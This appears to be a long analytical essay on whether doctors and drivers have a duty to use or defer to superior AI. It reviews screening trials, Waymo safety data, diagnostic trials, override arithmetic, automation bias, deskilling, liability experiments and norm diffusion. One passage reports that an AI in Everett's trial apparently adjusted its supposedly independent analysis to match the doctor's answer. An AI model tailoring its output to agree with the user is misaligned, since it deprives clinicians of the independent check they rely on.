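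Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited from the rise in sensitivity. The published figures imply that screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it, an increase of 1.4, yet interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the remaining tumours would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity rises either way, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers.

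The saving in labour may be the stronger argument for a duty to adopt such a system. If the software costs less than the reading time it saves, the burden in Hand's formula is below zero, and a screening programme would need a reason not to use it even if patients gained very little. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support having the software read them alone. Its results also can't be assumed to hold for other products, since the seven chest X-ray systems that researchers ran on the same patients differed almost fourfold in the share of cancers they detected.

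Tests of language models with real patients are only beginning. Sizov mentions a study that Google published in The Lancet in October 2026, in which patients talked to its diagnostic system AMIE during real urgent-care visits while doctors supervised the conversations live. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study in which patients get their usual care and, if they consent, also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Keeping doctors involved is a sensible precaution, but it means that neither study can show how patients would fare with the AI alone.

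### Better than whom?

The human average that Waymo compares its cars with includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. Waymo has defined a sober, attentive driver for its simulations, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

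Still, the size of Waymo's advantage greatly weakens the objection. To match the cars' record, a driver would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver, even though other people cause some of those crashes and care can't prevent them all.

Drivers can also reduce the risk they pose by buying a newer car. Swiss Re compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features, and Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Combined with the figures for all drivers, this implies that the newer cars had roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer claims than average, so their simpler technology achieves only a small part of Waymo's reduction.

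Waymo measures crashes per mile, but a person choosing how to get home cares about the whole trip, including the robotaxi's drive to the pickup. If a robotaxi drove half a mile empty for every mile with a passenger (an invented figure), the reduction in injury crashes per trip would be about 73 percent instead of 82. Bhargava and Berkey's argument would still hold at that figure, but it might not for a company whose cars were only slightly safer than human drivers and spent much of the day driving empty.

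The medical studies compare AI with different benchmarks. One compared Microsoft's system with a generalist working alone, while the Swedish study compared its system with two radiologists reading every scan. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so AI might bring a larger improvement there, but an American hospital can't tell from the Swedish results how large it would be.

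An overall advantage can also hide a group for whom the AI does worse. Gommers and colleagues found the gain in sensitivity at all ages and levels of breast density, and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco across the cities in its data, but Waymo has no record in Minnesota winters to compare with that of human drivers.

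## Does a human with the last word improve the result?

Even if evidence shows that an AI system is more accurate than doctors, they may still have reason to check it. If their corrections improve the final decisions, a hospital can use the system and still give doctors the last word, so the duty to defer to better AI can coexist with human final authority. If the corrections do more harm than good, giving doctors the last word causes more errors in patients' care, and the two norms conflict.

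### When an override helps

An override corrects an error if the human is right and the AI is wrong, and introduces one if the AI was right. So:

errors after review = the AI's errors − errors corrected + errors introduced

Overriding the AI improves the result only if the human is right more often than the AI in the cases overridden. On a yes-or-no question, the human must be right in more than half of those cases. When many diagnoses are possible, less than half can be enough, because some overrides replace one wrong diagnosis with another and don't change the number of correct diagnoses.

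A doctor can meet this condition while being less accurate than the AI overall. Suppose both answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, and the AI makes 100 errors and the doctor 200 (the figures are invented). They are both right about 740 patients and both wrong about 40. They disagree about the other 220, and the AI is right about 160 of those and the doctor about 60. The result depends on which disagreements lead to an override:

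| What the doctor does | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides only for a specific reason | 50 | 35 | 15 | 80 |
| Overrides a random half of the disagreements | 110 | 30 | 80 | 150 |
| Overrides at every disagreement | 220 | 60 | 160 | 200 |

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) defines the opportunity as the share of cases where a human would correct the AI, and the risk as the share where a human would spoil a right answer. Here the opportunity is 6 percent and the risk is 16 percent. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the human or the AI had it would be right for 96 percent of the patients, compared with 90 percent for the AI alone. A reviewer can therefore add a lot, but only by distinguishing the 60 cases where the human would correct the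 AI from the 160 where the human would spoil a right answer.

The condition changes if some errors are worse than others. If missing a brain bleed does five times as much harm as a false alarm, a doctor who overrides the AI's "no bleed" result does more good than harm as long as they are right more than one time in six. A doctor who dismisses the AI's warning of a bleed has to be right more than five times in six.

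Radiologists seem to override AI more readily in cases where their overrides are less likely to be right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how they used an AI system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They accepted the system's negative results more readily than its positive ones. But later scans were more likely to support them when they overrode a negative result and diagnosed a clot than when they rejected a positive one.

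### Experiments with older models

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to human final authority.

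People working with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by an average of 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

One team ran two of these tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on both. On hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On bird photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human review works worst when the AI is more accurate than the person, which is also when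 a duty to use AI would arise.

That may partly reflect how researchers ran the experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found only 10 in which researchers told participants whether their answers were right. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.3 better, though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else may account for the difference. Still, it gives hospitals a reason to tell doctors how their overrides turned out, and it casts doubt on the idea that explanations alone make doctors good judges of an AI's output.

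*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known medical trial, run in late 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients, and half of them could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

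Some of that gap may come from how people used the model. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors got no training in using it. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' results, even though it was better at the test than they were.

### Combining answers without a human decision

Doctors who are less accurate than an AI on average can still improve on its answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models from around early 2024 2,133 written cases that doctors had already diagnosed on an online platform. They then merged the doctors' and models' lists of diagnoses using a formula that gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources.

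Four of the five models beat the average doctor, but adding one doctor's list to any model's list still improved the result. The models failed to mention the right diagnosis in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model, and an individual doctor had mentioned it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they usually made different mistakes, so the right answer tended to get more support than any particular wrong one.

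Nobody had the last word in this study. The doctors never saw the models' answers, and a formula weighed both sets of answers. The study therefore shows that human information is valuable, but not that a human should make the final choice. The benefit was also smallest for the best model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains why the benefit might shrink further. In its mathematical model, the pair beats both the human and the AI alone only within a certain range of AI ability, and that range narrows as their information overlaps more. Above that range, it is best to bypass the human.

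### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Later trials have had better results than Goh's, though none has shown doctors clearly beating the AI they were using.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) customised GPT-4 to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and comment on the differences. In a trial of 70 doctors, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82 percent, up from 75 percent with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group (the paper gives both 87 and 90 percent), but the difference could be due to chance.

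The gap was larger with GPT-5. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, on difficult cases. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77 percent for GPT-5 alone. The main problem was that participants kept their own answers. Of the 178 responses where the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, 93 stayed wrong. Only 1 of the 69 responses that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion.

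*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) contains enough detail to test the override condition. 46 doctors working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, saw an answer with citations from an AI system called CORA, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. In 171 decisions, CORA was right and the doctor was initially wrong, and the doctor stayed wrong in 61 of them. In another 48, CORA was wrong and the doctor was initially right, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31. So when doctors stuck to their own view in these disagreements, they were right about one time in three. If they had always accepted CORA's answer, they would have made at least 30 fewer errors in 736 decisions.

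In all three trials, the doctor and the AI read the same written cases. The doctors therefore did not have the best reason to override the AI, which is knowing a fact that it lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. As a result, the trials may understate what doctors contribute in a clinic.

In a large trial in Kenyan clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed for 2.2 percent of those whose officers had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the AI, but it was compatible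 with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI to 1 more.

The researchers also had family doctors review 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings. The reviewers rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases. The officers followed it fully in 20 percent and partly in another 57 percent. The reviewers thought the officer's decision to follow or depart from the advice was justified in 28 percent of cases, though they hadn't examined the patients and may have missed some good reasons for those decisions. The officers probably lost some of the AI's benefit, although the trial can't show that patients would have done better if the officers had followed the advice.

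None of these trials used the strongest models available in late 2026. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so a doctor reviewing its answers has fewer chances to correct a wrong one and more chances to replace a right one with a mistake.

### Automation bias

People can also fail in the opposite way, through automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it, and acting on the system's incorrect advice. It attributes the bias to mental shortcuts, missed signs of error and a belief that the system's judgment is better than one's own.

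Automation bias can have a very large effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, automation bias occurred in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

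Signs of reliability can make doctors less careful. When CORA gave a wrong answer, doctors who had started out right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no citation supporting CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation did support it. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations experimentally. But the results show how average accuracy can rise while doctors get worse at catching the errors that make human review worthwhile.

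The same doctors rejected about a third of CORA's right answers when their own were wrong, and accepted about a third of its wrong answers when their own had been right. Telling them to trust AI more would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. They need to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This gets harder as the AI improves. Imagine a reviewer who corrects 90 percent of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 1 percent of its right answers:

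| The AI's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 19 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The reviewer remains excellent but introduces more errors than they correct once the AI's error rate falls below about 1.1 percent. Emanuel's forecast that doctors' corrections will increasingly be mistakes relies on this kind of calculation.

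The reviewer could respond by overriding less often. But a person who has approved 500 good outputs in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be good, and checking it thoroughly takes as much effort as before. Sparrow and Howard expected people supervising a nearly perfect car to stop paying attention for similar reasons. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* mentions an experiment in which recruiters given a better AI read CVs less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters given a deliberately flawed one. A reviewer who approves everything doesn't change the AI's accuracy at all. A hospital could find out whether its reviewers are still checking by occasionally giving them old cases with an output known to be wrong.

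### Does relying on AI erode skill?

A reviewer also must stay good enough at the task to notice an error. Deskilling is the loss of ability from relying on a machine. The most direct evidence of it in medicine comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on screen during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study covered only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

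A fall of a fifth within months is alarming if AI caused it. But doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so differences in the patients, the season or some other change at the centres might explain the drop.

A Norwegian follow-up found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

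| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The estimates were imprecise, so a modest decline is still possible, especially since some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

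The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. That would reassure a hospital whose system breaks down for a month, but not one that wants its doctors to check an AI every day. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may have relied little on the AI, since it didn't raise their detection rate when it was on.

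Training with AI doesn't necessarily make doctors less capable either. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better than those trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could explain the result.

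### Arrangements that keep a useful human contribution

The simplest way to protect a doctor's judgment from automation bias is to have the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This keeps the doctor's errors independent of the AI's, the condition that made the combinations in Zöller and colleagues' study work. It also helps prevent a diagnostic monoculture.

Having doctors answer before they see the AI's output has drawbacks, however. In Everett's trial, doctors who answered first scored about 9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the AI's output first. In Bentegeac's, doctors kept about half of their wrong first answers after seeing a correct suggestion. The AI's analysis also has to be independent of the doctor's. Everett and colleagues noticed signs that their AI, which had received the doctor's answer along with the case, was adjusting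 its supposedly independent analysis to match that answer.

So an independent first reading works better if the doctor who made it doesn't settle the disagreement alone. Zöller and colleagues suggest calling in another doctor when the first disagrees with the AI, as in the proposal Luxton describes, but also when the first has low confidence. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the second doctor would see 220 cases. The AI is right in 73 percent of those, so the second doctor has to be right more often than that to improve on the AI alone. A second doctor who always sided with the first would make the results worse.

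Another approach is to involve doctors only where they are most likely to help. The AI could refer its least certain cases to a doctor, who either decides afresh or reviews the AI's provisional answer. Suppose that the 200 least certain of the 1,000 cases contain 70 of the AI's 100 errors, so the AI is right in 65 percent of these cases. If doctors are right in 75 percent of them, total errors fall from 100 to 80. If doctors also find these cases hard and get only 60 percent right, total errors rise to 110. A hospital therefore needs to measure doctors' accuracy on the referred cases, and can't assume that a person should take over whenever the AI is unsure.

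The Swedish breast screening trial, in which AI chose which mammograms needed a second radiologist, is the best real-world support for directing human effort in this way. There is little other evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had divided a task between people and AI in advance. On average, these combinations did better than either people or AI alone, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

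Referral could also include cases where the AI has a known weakness, such as patients unlike those in its training data, and cases where a nurse or doctor has information the system lacks. Overrides are most likely to be right in these cases, but an AI's confidence score may not identify them.

These arrangements leave people with different amounts of authority. Calling in a second doctor keeps a human in charge of every disagreement. Referral gives people the last word on the 200 uncertain cases but leaves the other 800 to the AI, including 30 that it gets wrong. The AI is right in about 96 percent of those 800 cases, so a doctor who reviewed them all would have to be very selective about overruling it to avoid adding errors. A hospital that required this review without evidence that its doctors could be that selective would be putting human final authority ahead of accuracy.

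## Do people blame professionals who decline or overrule AI?

If people already accept a duty to use AI, they should blame professionals who break it. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine, by describing an injured patient to members of the public and asking them to judge the doctor. Participants tend to blame a doctor who overruled an AI system that turned out to be right. They seem to blame a doctor far less for never consulting the system.

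### Accepting or rejecting an AI's dose

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered eight scenarios in which an American doctor gets advice from an AI. They concluded that the doctor would face liability only for departing from standard care and injuring the patient, whatever the AI had recommended. The "safest" way to use medical AI, in their view, was therefore "as a confirmatory tool" (quoted in Ridley, *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). This liability rule would give doctors a legal reason to ignore unusual advice even when it was better for the patient. According to MedTech Dive, the scholars also warned that doctors might one day be liable for rejecting such advice when it was correct.

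Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested one of the scenarios in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. A hospital's AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 milligrams every three weeks or five times as much. Her doctor either accepts the advice or rejects it and gives the other dose. The treatment always harms her, so the AI is right whenever the doctor rejects its advice. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

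Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They wanted doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judge appoints, while American courts usually leave the decision to lay jurors. The average ratings were:

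| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Fivefold dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Fivefold dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

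In 2020, participants gave a higher score to the doctor who followed the AI's advice to give five times the standard dose than to the one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. The 2019 analysis had predicted that the two doctors who gave the standard dose would be judged best. Between doctors who gave the same dose, the one whose choice matched the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher, while giving the standard dose raised a doctor's score by only 0.68. The pattern was similar when participants judged what *most* doctors would have done, which matters wherever courts still defer to custom.

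Tobia and colleagues expected the advantage of following AI to grow as AI became more common. Among Americans in 2023, the advantage was 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Opinion may not have shifted, because the two studies recruited from different online panels, but there is no sign in these figures that the norm was getting stronger.

The German doctors rated accepting either dose about equally and rejecting the standard dose lowest, though even that averaged 5.31, well above the midpoint of 4. If they testified as court experts, they would apparently say that the doctor's choice was less sensible but still one a careful doctor might make, and such a choice isn't negligent.

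The ratings give some support to a duty to follow AI when it recommends standard care, though doctors already need a good reason to depart from standard care. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, people saw little difference between accepting and rejecting it, which leaves the doctor free to decide. In October 2025, Gerke told Medical Economics that using AI for confirmation was still the safest course "for now", but that jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice.

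### Radiologists who dismiss a warning

Every doctor in the dosage experiments had an AI, so the ratings can't show whether people punish doctors who reject its advice or go easy on doctors who accept it. Michael Bernstein's team at Brown University added a group with no AI in a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI. They asked 652 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 to judge one who had missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share in each group who sided with the patient or the patient's family:

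| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its warnings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When there was no AI, 56.3 percent of participants blamed the radiologist for missing the bleed. The share was about 17 points higher when an AI had found the bleed, so participants blamed the radiologist more for disagreeing with the AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was 50 percent, but chance could explain that drop, so it is not clear that agreeing with the AI protected the radiologist from blame.

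Even so, AI increases a radiologist's overall legal risk only if the radiologist dismisses nearly every correct warning, because AI also prevents injuries that could lead to lawsuits. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss ten bleeds, all ten patients would sue, and the percentages for the brain bleed are the chances of losing each case. The radiologist would lose 5.6 cases on average. If an AI flagged eight of those ten bleeds, a radiologist who dismissed all eight flags would lose an average of 6.8 cases, while one who heeded two of them would lose 5.4.

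Telling people that half of the AI's warnings were false removed the penalty for missing the bleed. It made little difference for the cancer, and with fewer than 140 people in each group, chance could explain that difference. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and have more sympathy for radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. That fits the results for false warnings. The drop from 50 to 34 percent may have another cause, because if a system whose all-clears are almost always right also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see.

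Disclosure could help radiologists who overrule very good systems as well as those who overrule poor ones. As with mammograms, many of a very good system's warnings can be false if the disease is rare. If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, an AI that catches 19 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other scans is right about 98 percent of the time, yet about half of its warnings are false. A radiologist's lawyer could truthfully give the jury that last figure even if the AI were more accurate than the radiologist.

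In 2026 Bernstein's team gave 282 new participants the stroke patient's case, in which the radiologist dismisses the AI's flag. Penn State reports that nearly 75 percent found fault with a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand. The second figure is close to the 56 percent who blamed a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study.

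People therefore seem more willing to forgive a radiologist for wrongly disagreeing with the AI if the radiologist put more effort into the decision. This supports a duty to follow the AI unless the professional can justify overriding it. But a second reading takes time, and Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh that time against the legal risk. Nobody has tested whether a second reading also helps when the AI misses the bleed.

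### From a questionnaire to a verdict

The participants in these experiments read a short summary and gave their opinions alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, though the parties settle with a likely verdict in mind. A judge can also dismiss a claim if nobody disputes that the doctor gave standard care, which would probably protect the doctor who refused to give five times the normal dose.

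Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) simulated a trial more closely in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*. They mailed a DVD of a realistic malpractice case to a national sample of Americans, and 655 returned usable answers. The doctor in the film had to decide whether to operate on a patient who might have appendicitis. In some versions he used the Alvarado score, a simple formula that rates how likely appendicitis is.

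Jurors sided with the doctor more often if his decision fitted the symptoms. Whether he had used the score made no difference to the verdict. But among jurors who found him liable, those who had seen him defy the score wanted a harsher punishment. (An early report of the same study, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), had also found an effect on verdicts, for doctors who ignored a score that pointed to appendicitis.)

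One explanation is that jurors who learn a lot about the patient judge the medical decision itself, whereas someone reading a short summary has little besides the AI's answer to judge by. If so, the radiology experiments exaggerate how much an AI's flag would matter in court. But jurors may be less impressed by a score that a doctor can add up by hand than by AI.

In both the dosage and the radiology experiments, overruling the AI always turned out to be a mistake, so participants never judged a doctor who had saved a patient by overruling a faulty AI. That is realistic for a malpractice trial, but colleagues see good overrides as well as bad ones, and both may affect what they think of a doctor who overrules the AI.

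### Doctors who never ask

The experiments on overruling AI are also a poor test of a duty to use *superior* AI, because participants didn't learn whether the system was more accurate than the doctor. In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2021) did give participants this information. The participants, university students, read about a doctor who had a computerised aid available but made the diagnosis without it.

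In their first experiment, not using the aid did not significantly affect how competent the doctor seemed, whether the patient did well or badly. In another, the patient always did badly, and the students learned that the aid was more accurate than the doctor. They still rated the doctor no lower than a doctor in a version that didn't mention an aid. Ratings were somewhat lower when the doctor distrusted the aid than when the doctor assumed it would only confirm the diagnosis. Ratings were low when the doctor consulted the aid and then ignored its advice.

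The students penalised the doctor who obtained good advice and rejected it, but not the one who never obtained it. This is odd if people believe in a duty to use AI, because a duty to consult it is less demanding than a duty to follow it and should be easier to accept. The students may have found it easier to picture the harm that the known advice would have prevented. Whatever the cause, a doctor who expected such reactions would have a reason not to seek advice.

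In experiments published in 2007, people thought less of physicians who used a computer diagnostic aid than of those who didn't (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*). The participants were students who imagined that they had an ankle fracture or a blood clot in a deep vein.

### What the public expects

Newer evidence is more favorable to doctors who use these aids. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, asked 730 British adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. In the scenario, the doctor consults a computer program that recommends a test to rule out a serious disease, and then either follows the recommendation or doesn't.

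Participants rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100 before they learned what was wrong with them. Those whose doctor followed the program were 14 to 20 points more satisfied, depending on the test. In one respect, this is stronger evidence of a norm than the mock-juror studies provide, because nobody yet knew whether the program was right. When the recommended test was non-invasive, the gap was about 17 points if the illness turned out to be minor and 31 if it was serious.

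But the program always recommended doing more, and participants were happier when it suggested an invasive test than when it suggested a gentler one. They may therefore have been rewarding thoroughness rather than obedience to the program. People might respond less favorably to an AI that advised against a test.

By the end, 21 percent of participants said that doctors should always use such programs, 43 percent said most of the time, and 7.5 percent said never. The sample was unusually well educated, with 40 percent holding a postgraduate degree. Nurek and Kostopoulou also cite an experiment in which people preferred an expert who used a decision aid to either the expert or the aid alone. These preferences support a duty to consult such aids and count against a duty to let them decide. Together with Pezzo's results, they suggest that people can want doctors to consult AI without blaming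 those who don't.

Surveys summarised in *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026) show that the public mostly holds the doctor responsible when something goes wrong. Doctors more often blame developers and institutions. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that holding doctors responsible places "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), hospitals expect doctors to rely on AI to avoid errors, but leave them to work out when it is wrong and to answer for the result.

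In the dosage experiments, people generally rated a doctor who had accepted harmful advice from the AI higher than one who had rejected good advice. Myers and his co-authors want hospitals to share the responsibility by giving doctors checklists for evaluating AI output, tracking how patients fare, and letting doctors practise on simulated cases. A doctor who overruled the AI could at least cite the checklist to defend the decision.

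### What doctors expect of each other

Professionals themselves show little sign of accepting a duty to follow AI. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, a 2022 survey, found that 82.5 percent of respondents agreed that the doctor's judgment should prevail when it conflicts with that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 8.4 percent agreed that the algorithm's should. Respondents could agree with more than one answer, and about 30 percent thought the patient should choose. The majority view closely matches the principle of human final authority, but these students had yet to practise.

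Working radiologists were just as unwilling to defer in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a small 2026 survey of 65 people who used AI to look for brain bleeds. Half of them trusted the system when it agreed with their reading, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. They were judging one product, and they might trust a better one more. But a radiologist sued for dismissing that system's warning could call colleagues like these as expert witnesses, and the mock jurors who blamed the radiologist heard from no such witnesses.

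## How a duty to follow AI could displace human final authority

A duty to use AI could displace human final authority only if it gained acceptance well beyond its advocates and also became stricter, requiring people to follow the system or let it take over instead of just consulting it. Mock jurors blame a radiologist more for dismissing a correct AI warning than for missing the same bleed without AI, but few doctors think they have to follow an AI's advice, and hardly any drivers think they have to let an AI drive.

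### How norms spread

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how new norms spread among countries. They distinguished three stages:

1. **Emergence.** Advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. They usually need an organisation to work through.
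2. **Cascade.** Once enough countries have adopted the norm, others follow quickly. Many do so less because the arguments convinced them than because they care about their reputation.
3. **Internalisation.** Laws, professional training and routine turn the norm into a habit, and people stop arguing about it.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink thought it rarely came before about a third of countries had adopted the norm, and that some countries' support mattered more than others'. For example, about 60 countries supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

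Many norms never get that far. A new norm has to compete with existing ones, and it does better when advocates can present it as an extension of something people already believe. Supporters of driverless cars do this by repeatedly comparing human driving to drunk driving or to giving patients a placebo. Doctors have internalised the norm of human final authority, so advocates of AI have more to overcome in medicine.

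The theory is about countries, so it is not a reason to expect a cascade once a third of doctors use AI. A big malpractice insurer or a specialty society could matter more than thousands of individual doctors.

The duty to use AI is still emerging in driving. Its most prominent advocates are doctors such as Jonathan Slotkin, Eric Topol and Daniel Kraft. Their open letter accuses governments of blocking self-driving cars but doesn't ask anyone to stop driving. The stricter claim that driving yourself will be wrong is still mostly confined to philosophers.

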